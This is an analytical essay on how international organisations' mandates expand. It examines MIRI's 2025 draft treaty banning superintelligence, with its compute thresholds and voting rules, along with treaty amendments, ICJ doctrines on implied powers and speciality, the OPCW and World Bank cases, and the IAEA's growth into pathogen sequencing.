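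The BWC also uses a purpose criterion. It forbids biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Members agreed in 1996 that this ban covers applications of genetic engineering and genome studies, which let them bring new science under the treaty without amending it.

Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) argue in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, a paper written for a biosecurity competition, that even a criterion this broad may leave gaps. They say the BWC's implicit focus on disease leaves out microbes that damage materials such as steel and concrete, as well as cyberattacks on biological production. They would extend the definition of a biological agent to cover harm to inanimate things, and the definition of a weapon to include computer code.

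Borkar and colleagues' point about microbes is debatable, because the treaty's prohibition does not mention disease and a government could argue that it already covers these microbes. Their proposal on computer code would change much more, because a few extra words in a definition would extend a biological treaty to computer security. They discuss a 2017 cyberattack that interrupted vaccine production at the drug company Merck. Nobody made a harmful organism, but under their wording such an attack could count as a biological weapon if its purpose was hostile.

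A criterion based on purpose also does not cover accidents, since a person who makes something dangerous by mistake has no hostile purpose. Where an accident could do as much harm as an attack, drafters need a limit that does not depend on intention.

A numerical threshold is such a limit. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with an explosive power above 150 kilotons. A number leaves little to argue about except the measurement. But it doesn't cover anything just below the limit, and it works only while it remains a good guide to the danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) therefore recommends a mechanism for updating thresholds on computing power in AI. Whoever updates the thresholds gains some control over the body's mandate.

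A closed list also leaves out anything nobody has thought of until members add it, while a purpose criterion covers it at once. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took a strong form of the second approach. It restricted all data on making atomic weapons or producing their material, except what a government commission had decided was safe to publish, so information that nobody had reviewed stayed secret.

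### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people, used all of these methods in its November 2025 draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would promise not to build or try to build it.

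Inspectors could not apply that definition to a system that does not exist yet. MIRI's researchers say they would prefer to regulate training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this in advance, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy. Developers train an AI system by adjusting its internal settings through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the draft limits that number.

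Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that many in about a week. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Above 10²² operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same sixteen chips about two years.

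The ban on post-training (further training of an existing system) starts lower, at 10²³ operations. It is mainly meant for systems that developers built before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 systems with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and had published many of them for anyone to download. An agreement could not recall those copies, but it could forbid major improvements to them.

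MIRI deliberately set the main ban below the amount of computation leading developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the most capable at the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that it is fundamentally uncertain how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so MIRI left a large margin.

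The margin would shrink as methods improved. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To stop the same systems after *t* years, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ. After a little more than four years it would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring begins. Continuing to lower the threshold would eventually ban computations that ordinary computers can do, but leaving it fixed would allow increasingly capable systems.

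This is the main reason the draft also restricts research. Its Article VIII covers methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the computation it needs, methods for training outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and advances in making them. A research division would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, and governments would have to monitor the controlled kinds. The article permits and encourages work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

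Two other provisions affect doubtful cases. Above 10²² operations, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique would be forbidden until officials approved it. If a developer exceeds the numerical limits without authorisation, the draft presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove that purpose.

### Who could change the draft's limits

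The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, and an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had very different voting rules.

| Decision | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Change a training threshold or a research limit | Majority of a 15-member council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes the change |
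| Make an urgent change | Director-General alone, for 30 days | Director-General alone, for 30 days |
| Keep an urgent change after 30 days | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Exempt an activity, such as medical technology | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes the exemption |
| Amend the text | No member state objects | Consensus of the council |

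In the earlier draft, the council needed only ten members present to do business. If all ten voted, six governments could change a threshold for the whole world. The later draft replaces that majority with a veto for each council member, so neither the United States nor China could be bound by a limit it had opposed, but every other government would lose its vote. Both drafts let the Director-General act alone for a month when delay would pose a security risk, which is the 1946 consultants' option of administrative action with a time limit.

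The power to change research limits is less clear than the table suggests. Article III of the later draft lists the articles whose technical definitions the technical body may propose to change. The earlier draft included Article VIII, on research, in this list, but the later draft omits it. Yet Article VIII itself lets the body modify the article's definitions through the Article III process, and the emergency clause explicitly mentions research. The omission may be a slip, but in a real treaty a government could use it to argue that only an amendment can widen the research ban.

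The two drafts differ most on amendment. The earlier one required every member state to accept a change, although silence for 90 days would count as acceptance if the council had recommended it. In the later one, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees. The council must send its proposals to all members with an explanation, and other members may make suggestions, but the council is free to ignore them. MIRI's notes describe amendments as needing substantial support from the parties, but Article XIV requires only the agreement of two governments, unless they have admitted others to the council.

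Leaving would be a weak form of protest for a member that disliked an amendment. It could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other states could still take action against it, including military action as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

### Whether the draft could reach beyond AI

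The draft gives the technical body no authority over laboratories, organisms or genetic data as such. The body could examine genetic data if a developer used them in a monitored training run, because inspectors may see all the training data. That power would not extend to the same data in a hospital's database.

Some of the body's powers extend past AI systems. Members could not sell advanced chips to non-members without its authorisation, even if the chips had nothing to do with AI. The definition of an advanced chip includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The notes to Article VIII also allow for future restrictions on other routes to superintelligence, such as connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain. A ban on AI research could thus affect neuroscience if officials decided that a line of work was likely to produce superintelligence.

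To go further, the council would have to amend the text. Article XIV allows revisions "as necessary to ensure its purposes are achieved", which ties them to preventing superintelligence. But the same article also allows for amendments that change the purposes of individual articles, and it doesn't bar the council from any subject. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted the technical body to monitor companies that make DNA, they could argue that a hostile AI might use those companies, and amend the agreement without any other country's vote.

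### Objections to the draft's scope

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad, because it could include spellcheckers. It covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions. The researchers are reluctant to narrow it to today's methods, since developers would then have a reason to look for methods outside the definition. The thresholds reduce the problem in practice because a spellchecker does not need 10²² operations, but the research limits have no numerical threshold.

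The research ban is more controversial. The researchers agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computation would fail without it. They point to sudden advances as well as the steady annual improvement. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 in one step. Another advance like that could make a threshold obsolete with little warning. This is a good argument that thresholds alone are insufficient, but it does not show that officials can reliably distinguish forbidden research from permitted research, a task the draft leaves mostly to the research division.

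Some critics say a shorter halt would be enough if AI systems could help make AI safe. The draft's limits would prevent developers from building more capable systems for that work. MIRI's researchers reply that this plan depends on early systems being trustworthy or controllable, and that nobody can be confident of either.

A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds wanted enforceability to be a central consideration. The reader thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. No inspectorate could police computing on such a small scale. The draft reflects some of this reasoning, leaving clusters of up to sixteen chips unmonitored partly because smaller ones would be too hard to find. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 likewise allowed underground nuclear tests because they were difficult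 to detect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also defends thresholds on practical grounds, as imperfect but among the best options currently available for identifying high-risk models.

Critics also fear that governments would use the monitoring of chips and researchers for political control. MIRI's researchers reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might be left in charge of it. They suggest multilateral controls, transparency and a narrow scope of authority as safeguards. Article XIV undermines the limit on scope, because the two governments with the most power under the agreement could also widen it.

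## Identifying the routes by which a mandate grows

Under MIRI's draft, two governments could widen an agency's authority by agreeing on new text. Members of existing bodies have rarely been able to change a charter so easily, and they have often extended a mandate without changing it. They can vote to give the staff a new job, or accept a legal argument that the existing text already covers it. The UN Security Council can also impose new duties from outside. These routes differ in who has to agree and which documents record the agreement, so both are worth checking when judging a proposal.

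The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained in a 1949 advisory opinion how an international body can have powers that its charter does not mention, and in a 1996 opinion it explained the limits of such powers.

### Implied powers

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat mediating for the UN. The UN Charter did not say whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for such a death, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice. The Court's opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), became the main authority on implied powers, which a body has because its functions require them, even though its charter does not state them.

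The judges started from the difference between a state, which has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, and an organisation, whose rights depend on its purposes and functions. They looked for the UN's purposes and functions in its founding documents and later practice. The members had given the UN tasks it could not carry out if 58 foreign ministries had to act together on every claim. The judges concluded that the members must therefore have given it the capacity to claim for its own losses.

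Compensation for the victim's family was harder to justify, because a person's own state normally brings such a claim. The judges based their reasoning on the UN's work, which sends people into dangerous places, and on the Charter's requirement that UN staff be independent of any government. Someone who had to rely on his own state for protection might not stay independent, so the UN had to be able to protect him, including by claiming on his behalf. The general test is that a power must follow "by necessary implication" from the charter and be essential to the body's duties. The Court took this test from a 1926 opinion on the International Labour Organization.

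All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, but four voted against letting it claim for the victim's. One of them, Green Hackworth of the United States, argued that a body should have only the implied powers it needs in order to use its express ones. The majority had reasoned from a much wider starting point, the UN's functions in general. Hackworth also doubted that the power was necessary, since the victim's own government could bring the claim. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, an editorial comment in a law journal, also observed that the Court had gone beyond the Charter's articles, in particular by allowing claims against governments that were not members.

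Under the majority's approach, a body's powers depend heavily on how its charter describes its functions. If the description is broad, lawyers can derive many powers from it.

### The principle of speciality

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, where all WHO's members vote, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the weapons' effects on health and the environment. In its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It relied on the principle of speciality, the rule that an international organisation may act only within the purposes for which states created it.

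The Assembly had reasoned that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only appropriate response, and that prevention required clarity about whether the weapons were legal. The judges agreed that WHO could study the effects of nuclear weapons on health and take measures to protect people from them. But a bomb injures people in the same way whether or not its use is lawful, so the answer would not change what WHO had to do. In 1987 a WHO group had written that it was not the group's place to outline the political steps that could remove the threat.

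The judges also considered the rest of the UN system, which assigns responsibility for health to WHO and leaves disarmament and the use of force to the UN itself. If an agency could take up the legality of a weapon just by showing that the weapon affected its objectives, the idea of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing. WHO's objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples, and nearly all human activities affect that. On the same day, the Court answered a very similar question from the UN General Assembly.

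WHO's supporters pointed out that the Assembly had passed its resolution by the required majority. The Court replied that members can follow the voting rules and still exceed the body's powers. It also looked for evidence that members had come to accept a wider reading of WHO's charter. Consistent practice can show such agreement, but a single resolution that some members opposed could not. A government that dislikes an expansion therefore has a reason to object at the time and have its objection recorded.

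### How the two doctrines conflict

The International Court of Justice set out the doctrines of implied powers and speciality in the same paragraph of its 1996 opinion, quoting its own words from 1949. Implied powers extend a body's authority to whatever its functions need, while speciality limits the body to the purposes its founders chose.

One way to reconcile the two cases is that a body can acquire new means by implication, but not new ends. In 1949 the UN wanted to claim compensation, a new means of doing a job its members had clearly given it. In 1993 WHO wanted a ruling on a matter its members had left to another organisation.

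A body's purpose can be described narrowly or broadly. Suppose a nuclear agency wants to inspect laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. The inspections serve a new end if the agency's purpose is to keep nuclear material out of weapons, but they are only a new means if its purpose is to protect people from weapons of mass destruction. Neither opinion gives a rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

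Courts seldom settle how far an international body's mandate goes, so in practice its members and officials usually decide. The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion only when an authorised body asks for one, and the opinion does not bind states as a judgment would. According to the United Nations record, one speaker made this second point when the General Assembly's legal committee discussed the 1949 opinion. In 1996 the Court repeated that each organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction.

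### Amending the treaty

Formal amendment is the clearest route because governments put the expansion in writing and each decides whether to accept it. Amendments to two environmental treaties had very different results.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, had encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate. The treaty's parties can vote to tighten the limits on substances it already controls, and the vote binds all of them. HFCs were not among those substances, so controlling them required an amendment. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed one in 2009. India and China resisted for several years, partly because they thought HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. The parties adopted an amendment by consensus in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It needed only 20 ratifications and took effect at the start of 2019.

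The Kigali Amendment binds only the states that ratify it. By 7 November 2025, 169 had done so, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). Madagascar became the 174th on 10 August 2026, as the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026) reports, and the amendment binds it from 8 November. Madagascar's ratification left 24 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties outside the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat had set a goal of reaching all of them by the 2026 meeting.

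The London Protocol of 1996 restricts the dumping of waste at sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, provides its secretariat. In the 2000s companies began to propose ocean fertilisation, adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton will grow and absorb carbon dioxide. On 18 October 2013 the parties adopted an amendment to regulate marine geoengineering, their term for deliberate interventions in the ocean's natural processes that could have harmful effects. The amendment has not yet entered into force. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes it as a legally binding regime "when in force".

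The amendment needs acceptances from two-thirds of the parties to the Protocol. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* lists nine: the United Kingdom (2016), Finland (2017), the Netherlands and Norway (2018), Estonia (2019), Germany (2020), Australia (2024), and Denmark and Croatia (2025). The IMO counted 55 parties in 2024, so the amendment needs 37 acceptances and is 28 short. The target can rise when a state joins the Protocol without accepting the amendment. When governments adopted the amendment, the Protocol had 43 parties, according to PortNews (2013), a shipping news service, so the target was 29. Nine acceptances in almost thirteen years have therefore reduced the shortfall by only one. At the average pace since 2013, closing it would take about another forty years.

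Even then, the amendment would bind only the states that had accepted it. The University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* sets out this rule for a 2009 amendment on exporting carbon dioxide for burial under the seabed. That amendment has stalled too, but in 2019 the parties decided that governments could apply it provisionally without waiting for other states to accept it.

The low threshold helped Kigali take effect quickly, but it does not explain why more than two-thirds of the treaty's members have now ratified the amendment, enough to meet the London Protocol's standard. Money and trade are more likely explanations. A fund helps developing countries pay for the change, and from 2033 parties must stop trading HFCs with states outside the amendment. A government gains little by accepting the London amendment early, especially if nobody is fertilising the sea near its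 coast.

Some charters let a majority bind every member. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute applies to all members once two-thirds have accepted it, though a member unwilling to accept the change may leave. Someone judging a proposed amendment should therefore read the charter's amendment clause first.

The London parties have meanwhile extended their treaty's reach by resolution. In 2008, five years before the amendment, they adopted a resolution placing ocean fertilisation within the scope of the Protocol and its 1972 predecessor. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that they did this by interpreting the word "dumping". Research might fall outside the definition if it met certain requirements, but the parties said they should treat large-scale use as dumping and not allow it. The IMO says this resolution and a 2010 one on assessing research continue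 to apply until the amendment takes effect.

At their 2025 meeting, the parties made a plan to win more ratifications, but they also agreed to work on another resolution clarifying how the treaties apply to geoengineering, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. In October 2026 they adopted frameworks for assessing research into ocean fertilisation, the addition of alkaline substances to seawater, and the sinking of plant matter in the ocean, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). Much of the expansion is therefore already under way without the legal force an amendment would give it, although the list of ratifications alone would suggest that it had failed.

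### Voting for a new function

Members can also give the staff a new task without amending the treaty. The OPCW's members did this in June 2018, when they told its staff to name those responsible for chemical attacks.

From 2014 an OPCW mission in Syria could report whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a separate team, run jointly by the OPCW and the UN, that could name the attackers. That team's work ended in late 2017 after Russia vetoed proposals to renew it. A few months later attackers used Novichok in Salisbury, and Britain asked for a special session of the OPCW's members.

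On 27 June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify who carried out attacks in Syria. The decision also lets the OPCW provide expert help to any other member that asks for it in identifying who carried out an attack on its territory. The treaty requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, so with 106 votes cast, 71 would have been enough. The OPCW had 193 members at the time, so fewer than half voted for the change.

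Russia objected that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame, that this power belonged to the Security Council, and that a new function required an amendment. Supporters relied instead on an article that lets the conference of member states act to promote the treaty's object and purpose. The choice of route decided the outcome, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment.

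The supporters' case is fairly strong under the principle of speciality, since the treaty aims to rule out any use of chemical weapons and naming users serves that aim. The case for an implied power is weaker. The organisation had worked for 21 years without the power, so opponents could call it useful but not essential. No court has ruled on the question.

The 2018 vote was a clear case of control expansion. States that voted against the decision could not opt out of it. In November 2018 members approved a budget that included the new investigators' work, by 99 votes to 27, and the states that voted against it still owed their share. The Syrian government refused to deal with the investigators, but they could publish without its help. By February 2024 they had issued four reports, blaming Syrian government forces in three and the Islamic State group in one. In April 2021 members suspended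 Syria's voting rights in the OPCW by 87 votes to 15.

### Rereading the charter

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, expanded its mandate more quietly. Its charter forbids it to interfere in a member's political affairs and allows only economic considerations to affect its decisions. By the late 1980s its staff had come to believe that many projects were failing because of weak courts, poorly run civil services and unreliable public accounts. Fixing these problems would mean changing how a country was governed, which looked like the political interference the charter forbids.

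The Bank's general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, argued in a legal memorandum in December 1990 that the Bank could support reforms of laws, courts, civil services and public accounting, because an economy needs predictable rules and competent administration. He said it could not take sides in party politics or favour one form of government over another. Under his reading, much of governance reform counted as an economic matter, so the Bank could take it on without amending its charter.

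Van den Meerssche (2017), in *The evolving mandate of the world bank*, treats this as an example of "competence creep" but does not think the charter had become irrelevant. Shihata had to balance the Bank's purposes against the charter's limits, and this shaped what the Bank then did. The Bank's idea of the rule of law did not match any established legal doctrine. Van den Meerssche traces it partly to regression analysis, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another. This suggests that "economic" is a weak boundary, because each study that links another part of government to economic performance gives the Bank's lawyers a reason to move that boundary.

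Shihata's argument resembles the one the Court rejected in WHO's case. The Assembly said that nuclear weapons affect health, and Shihata said that governance affects the economy. The cases differ in that lending for reform was close to the Bank's ordinary work, while WHO was asking for a legal judgement on warfare that the UN system had left to others. But nobody brought the Bank's reading before the Court, so it was never tested in the same way.

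Sinclair, in *To Reform the World* (2017), argues that such growth has been common. He describes how the International Labour Organization between the world wars, the UN in the two decades after 1945, and the World Bank from the 1950s to the 1990s all took on new roles without formal amendment. The UN Charter, for instance, does not mention peacekeeping. Sinclair calls this mission creep and objects to it on political as well as legal grounds. He thinks it allowed these organisations to remake states and societies on a broadly Western, liberal model. If he is right, calling a new task "technical" or "economic" can hide a choice that members would have wanted to debate.

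Dissent is difficult on this route. Shihata's memorandum went to the Bank's executive directors, who represent member countries and whose votes are weighted largely by financial contribution, so borrowing countries have less say than lending ones. A government can refuse a loan that comes with governance reforms, but a poor country may have few other lenders. Outsiders may also have trouble finding out what happened, because the change needs no ratification or roll-call vote and a legal memorandum can stay internal.

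### Instruction from the Security Council

New duties can also come from outside the body's membership. Under the UN Charter, all UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, although only fifteen states sit on the Council.

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It requires every state to refrain from helping such groups obtain these weapons, to pass and enforce laws against their obtaining them, and to control the relevant materials within its borders. The existing treaties were mainly about what states did, and some states had not joined them. A new worldwide treaty could have taken years to negotiate and would have bound only the states that ratified it.

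Several governments thought the Council was exceeding its role. Pakistan, which voted for the resolution, said during the negotiations that fifteen states should not make laws for all the others. India, which was not on the Council, also warned against the Council acting as a legislature. Supporters argued that terrorists could exploit whichever country had the weakest laws. That is a good argument for binding every state, but it does not answer the objection that most of them had no vote.

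In Resolution 1540, the Security Council created its own committee to monitor how states carried out the resolution, rather than giving the work to an existing agency. The resolution provides that its obligations do not alter the responsibilities of the IAEA or the OPCW. The committee was to last up to two years at first, but the Council has renewed it several times, most recently until November 2032, by which time it will have lasted at least 28 years.

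The Council can also give a task to an existing body. In resolution 687 of April 1991, after the Gulf War, it asked the head of the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear sites and to remove or destroy anything usable for weapons. The agency had no such power under its ordinary safeguards. It is legally separate from the UN but has an agreement with it to cooperate with the Council. Iraq had to accept the inspectors. This route suits emergencies in which the permanent members agree, but it is unavailable when one of them is protecting the state in question, as Russia was in the Syrian case.

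### Telling the routes apart

A single expansion can use more than one route. The OPCW's vote depended on a reading of its treaty, and the London parties have used resolutions while their amendment has yet to take effect. In such cases it helps to identify which decision gives the staff permission to act. Some growth involves none of these decisions, as when a body widens its technical assistance one request at a time. The IAEA came to support pathogen sequencing this way.

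| Route | Who decides | Are states that object bound? | What it leaves on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment (Kigali, London Protocol) | Members at a conference, then each government separately | Usually not, though under some charters, including the IAEA's, an amendment binds all members once two-thirds accept it | The new text and a dated list of ratifications |
| Vote on a new function (OPCW, 2018) | A majority of members, often two-thirds of those voting | Yes, in that the staff may act and every member shares the cost | A numbered decision, the vote count and a budget line |
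| Reinterpretation (World Bank, 1990) | The body's lawyers, with the acceptance of its governing board | In practice yes, unless they can refuse the service | A legal memorandum, possibly internal, and later a change in the projects it pays for |
| Outside instruction (resolution 1540) | The Security Council, with no veto by a permanent member | Yes, including states that had no vote | A public resolution, the record of the debate and later renewals |

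## A worked case: the nuclear agency and pathogen sequencing

The IAEA trains and equips laboratories that sequence pathogens, although its members have never amended its Statute to mention them. Its staff came to this work over several decades, mainly by adopting better versions of tests they already used on farm animals. In 2020 the agency's head combined much of this work in one large project, which members debated only after he had launched it.

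### What the Statute allows

Article II directs the IAEA to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to health, among other things. Article III authorises the agency to support research on atomic energy, and its "development and practical application", for peaceful uses. The agency may also perform any service useful in that work, provide equipment for it and encourage the training of scientists. Under Article XI, a member may request help setting up a project. The Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, considers the request.

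These clauses on assistance all refer to atomic energy, so the word "health" in Article II would not by itself let the agency run a general vaccination campaign. The agency could teach vets a laboratory test if the test was a practical application of atomic energy, so its authority to teach them depended largely on how the tests worked.

The agency came to animal disease through farming. In 1964 it formed a joint division with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to apply nuclear techniques to crops, soil and livestock. At the time, some of the most sensitive tests for substances in blood used radioactivity.

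### The radioactive label and what replaced it

A radioimmunoassay, developed around 1960, measures how much of a substance is in a patient's or animal's blood, using antibodies that stick to that substance. A technician mixes the antibodies with the blood and a known amount of the substance carrying a radioactive label. Any of the substance already in the blood competes with the labelled version for places on the antibodies, so the less radioactivity the antibodies pick up, the more of the substance the blood contains.

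In 1971 researchers replaced the radioactive label with an enzyme that causes a change of colour. The new test, called ELISA, needed no radiation licence, and its ingredients lasted longer because they did not decay. Veterinary laboratories had good reason to switch, and the agency taught them the new method.

Genetic tests changed in a similar way. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which dates from 1983, copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. Early users often detected the copies with a radioactive probe, but the copying never required radioactivity. In the version laboratories used for COVID-19, an enzyme first converts the virus's RNA into DNA, and a dye then glows more brightly as the copies accumulate.

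The IAEA calls PCR "nuclear-derived" in an illustrated guide to COVID-19 testing, published in *Zoonotic Diseases* (2021), an issue of its magazine. The same guide explains that laboratories detect the virus by fluorescence. The term is fair in that laboratories once used radioactive material to read PCR results, but readers learn little from it about the test today, because a laboratory can run PCR without any such material or anyone trained in nuclear science.

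The link is weaker still for sequencing. Frederick Sanger's 1977 method used radioactive labels, which fluorescent dyes began to replace in the 1980s. The newer machines that read whole genomes detect light or small changes in electric current, and have never used such labels. They are "nuclear-derived" only in the sense that they do the same job as an older method that once used radioactivity.

Some of the agency's work on animal disease is still nuclear in the ordinary sense. Its scientists measure isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight) in the feathers and droppings of wild birds to work out where the birds have been, then combine the results with records of bird flu to trace how the virus travels. The agency also develops vaccines by exposing pathogens to radiation, which stops them from multiplying but leaves their structure intact for the immune system to recognise. Muchadeyi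 and Wijewardana report that this work has covered more than 25 pathogens in *Veterinary Laboratory Networks*, slides from the agency's animal health section dated February 2025.

A strict reader of the Statute could accept the feathers and the vaccines but object to the sequencing machines. The agency's members have been less strict. Their 2020 resolution on the subject used the phrase "nuclear and nuclear-derived" for techniques or technologies in four of its twelve operative paragraphs. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Agency's activities related to nuclear science, technology and applications* (2024), members noted the importance of its support for "next generation sequencing", in a paragraph that does not call the technique nuclear or nuclear-derived. The omission may be shorthand, since this is one line in the preamble of a long resolution on nuclear science, but it suggests that members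 no longer felt much need to justify sequencing by its connection to nuclear technology.

### From cattle plague to COVID-19

The agency and the FAO first organised veterinary laboratories in Africa and Asia to fight rinderpest, a cattle disease. The world was declared free of rinderpest in 2011, but the laboratories kept working together against other diseases, including African swine fever, which kills pigs. Their network is now called VETLAB, and the agency's documents give both 2012 and 2013 as the year it began.

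Outbreaks added to the network's work. The agency began supporting countries in Central and Eastern Africa after reports of Ebola in 2012, so it already had materials and instructions for identifying strains when the much larger West African epidemic broke out. During that epidemic it helped check PCR results, supplied equipment and trained medical and veterinary staff, including in the use of protective clothing. In 2017 Uganda asked for help with unexplained bird deaths. The agency sent an emergency team, and tests identified a strain of bird flu.

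In 2020 governments needed to test large numbers of people for COVID-19, and the agency already knew how to buy PCR machines, ship them and train people to use them. It offered support to 128 countries and territories and supplied almost 300 laboratories and health institutions. According to the agency's magazine, this was the largest technical cooperation project in its history.

A programme that had grown out of livestock farming was now helping hospitals diagnose people. The agency could use the technique it already knew, because PCR works the same way on samples from cows and people. It also needed no new legal powers, because countries wanted the machines.

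In June 2020, while that help was still going out, the agency's Director General, Rafael Mariano Grossi, launched Zoonotic Disease Integrated Action (ZODIAC). The IAEA said in its launch announcement that the project would create a worldwide network of national laboratories for early detection of zoonotic diseases, which can pass from animals to people. Grossi told the Board of Governors that it was "essential to pull these diverse strands together" into one framework.

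The IAEA's *ZOonotic Disease Integrated ACtion*, a brochure for the project, promised countries laboratory equipment, maps of animal disease to help them make quick decisions, a response team for emergencies, new diagnostic methods, and research on how zoonotic diseases affect patients, including those who already have cancer or heart disease. Under the heading "Why the IAEA?", the agency cited its expertise in nuclear science, its laboratories, its existing networks, its ways of delivering technology and its experience of earlier outbreaks. Most of these advantages would have been just as useful if none of the tests had involved radioactivity. They are examples of path dependence, since the agency could build on things it had already paid for.

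### How members approved and paid for it

Grossi presented ZODIAC to the Board on 15 June 2020, the day it launched. He submitted the paper "for information", so he was not asking the Board to approve the project. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, took up the subject that September. South Africa introduced a resolution on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, and the conference adopted it without a vote, according to the IAEA's *Plenary Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (2020).

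In the resolution, which the IAEA (2020) published with that session's other decisions, members welcomed the proposal but asked for information it lacked: an analysis of countries' needs, a detailed plan, a timetable, and an account of the money and staff required. They also told the agency to concentrate on nuclear and nuclear-derived technologies. The project thus had a name and a public launch before members had seen the full case for it.

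Members recommended that the agency seek extrabudgetary funding, which is voluntary gifts on top of the contributions every member owes. They also wanted it to prioritize its tasks according to how much it raised. Governments that doubted the project could therefore let it go ahead without paying for it. Opponents of the OPCW's 2018 decision on chemical attacks did not have that option, because they owed their share of the investigators' budget.

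By June 2023, fifteen countries had given or pledged €13.7 million, according to the IAEA's *ZODIAC*. Spread over three years, that is a little over 1 per cent of the agency's annual budget. The United States, one of the donors, separately gave VETLAB $1.9 million in September 2020, on top of more than $3 million it had given earlier, according to *United States contributes additional $2 million to IAEA* (U.S. Mission to International Organizations in Vienna, 2020).

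Voluntary funding also limits what the agency can deliver. Muchadeyi and Wijewardana report that only 33 of VETLAB's 71 laboratories participate fully, because funds are short. The others get emergency help and technical support on request.

### The worry about duplication

In 2020, WHO already dealt with human outbreaks, and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, then the OIE) set standards for detecting and controlling animal diseases. The two had published a joint guide to managing zoonotic diseases with the FAO. ZODIAC would make the nuclear agency the fourth organisation in this area. The agency's members mentioned the risk of duplication in three operative paragraphs of their 2020 resolution and told it to work with the other bodies.

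The heads of those bodies were publicly supportive. The IAEA's *Plenary Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2021) includes a report on a forum at which the head of WHO recognised the agency's contribution to veterinary laboratories and pandemic preparedness, and the head of the OIE called for closer collaboration. Because the agency hosted the forum, these messages are weak evidence that nobody minded the overlap, but they make it unlikely that WHO regarded the project as an intrusion.

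Diplomats were franker a year later, when a General Conference committee reviewed a new resolution line by line. According to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Second Meeting* (2022), South Africa's representative recalled that a major issue before the launch had been "the potential for the Agency's mandate to creep". She wanted the resolution to mention WHO's invitation to the agency to join a preparedness network, because it helped show that the agency was well placed to do this work. An agency official added that WHO had approached the agency, whereas in the past the agency had offered its services.

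WHO's invitation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about duplication, since WHO was the body most likely to be duplicated. It does not settle whether the nuclear agency's Statute permits the work, because WHO has no authority to decide that.

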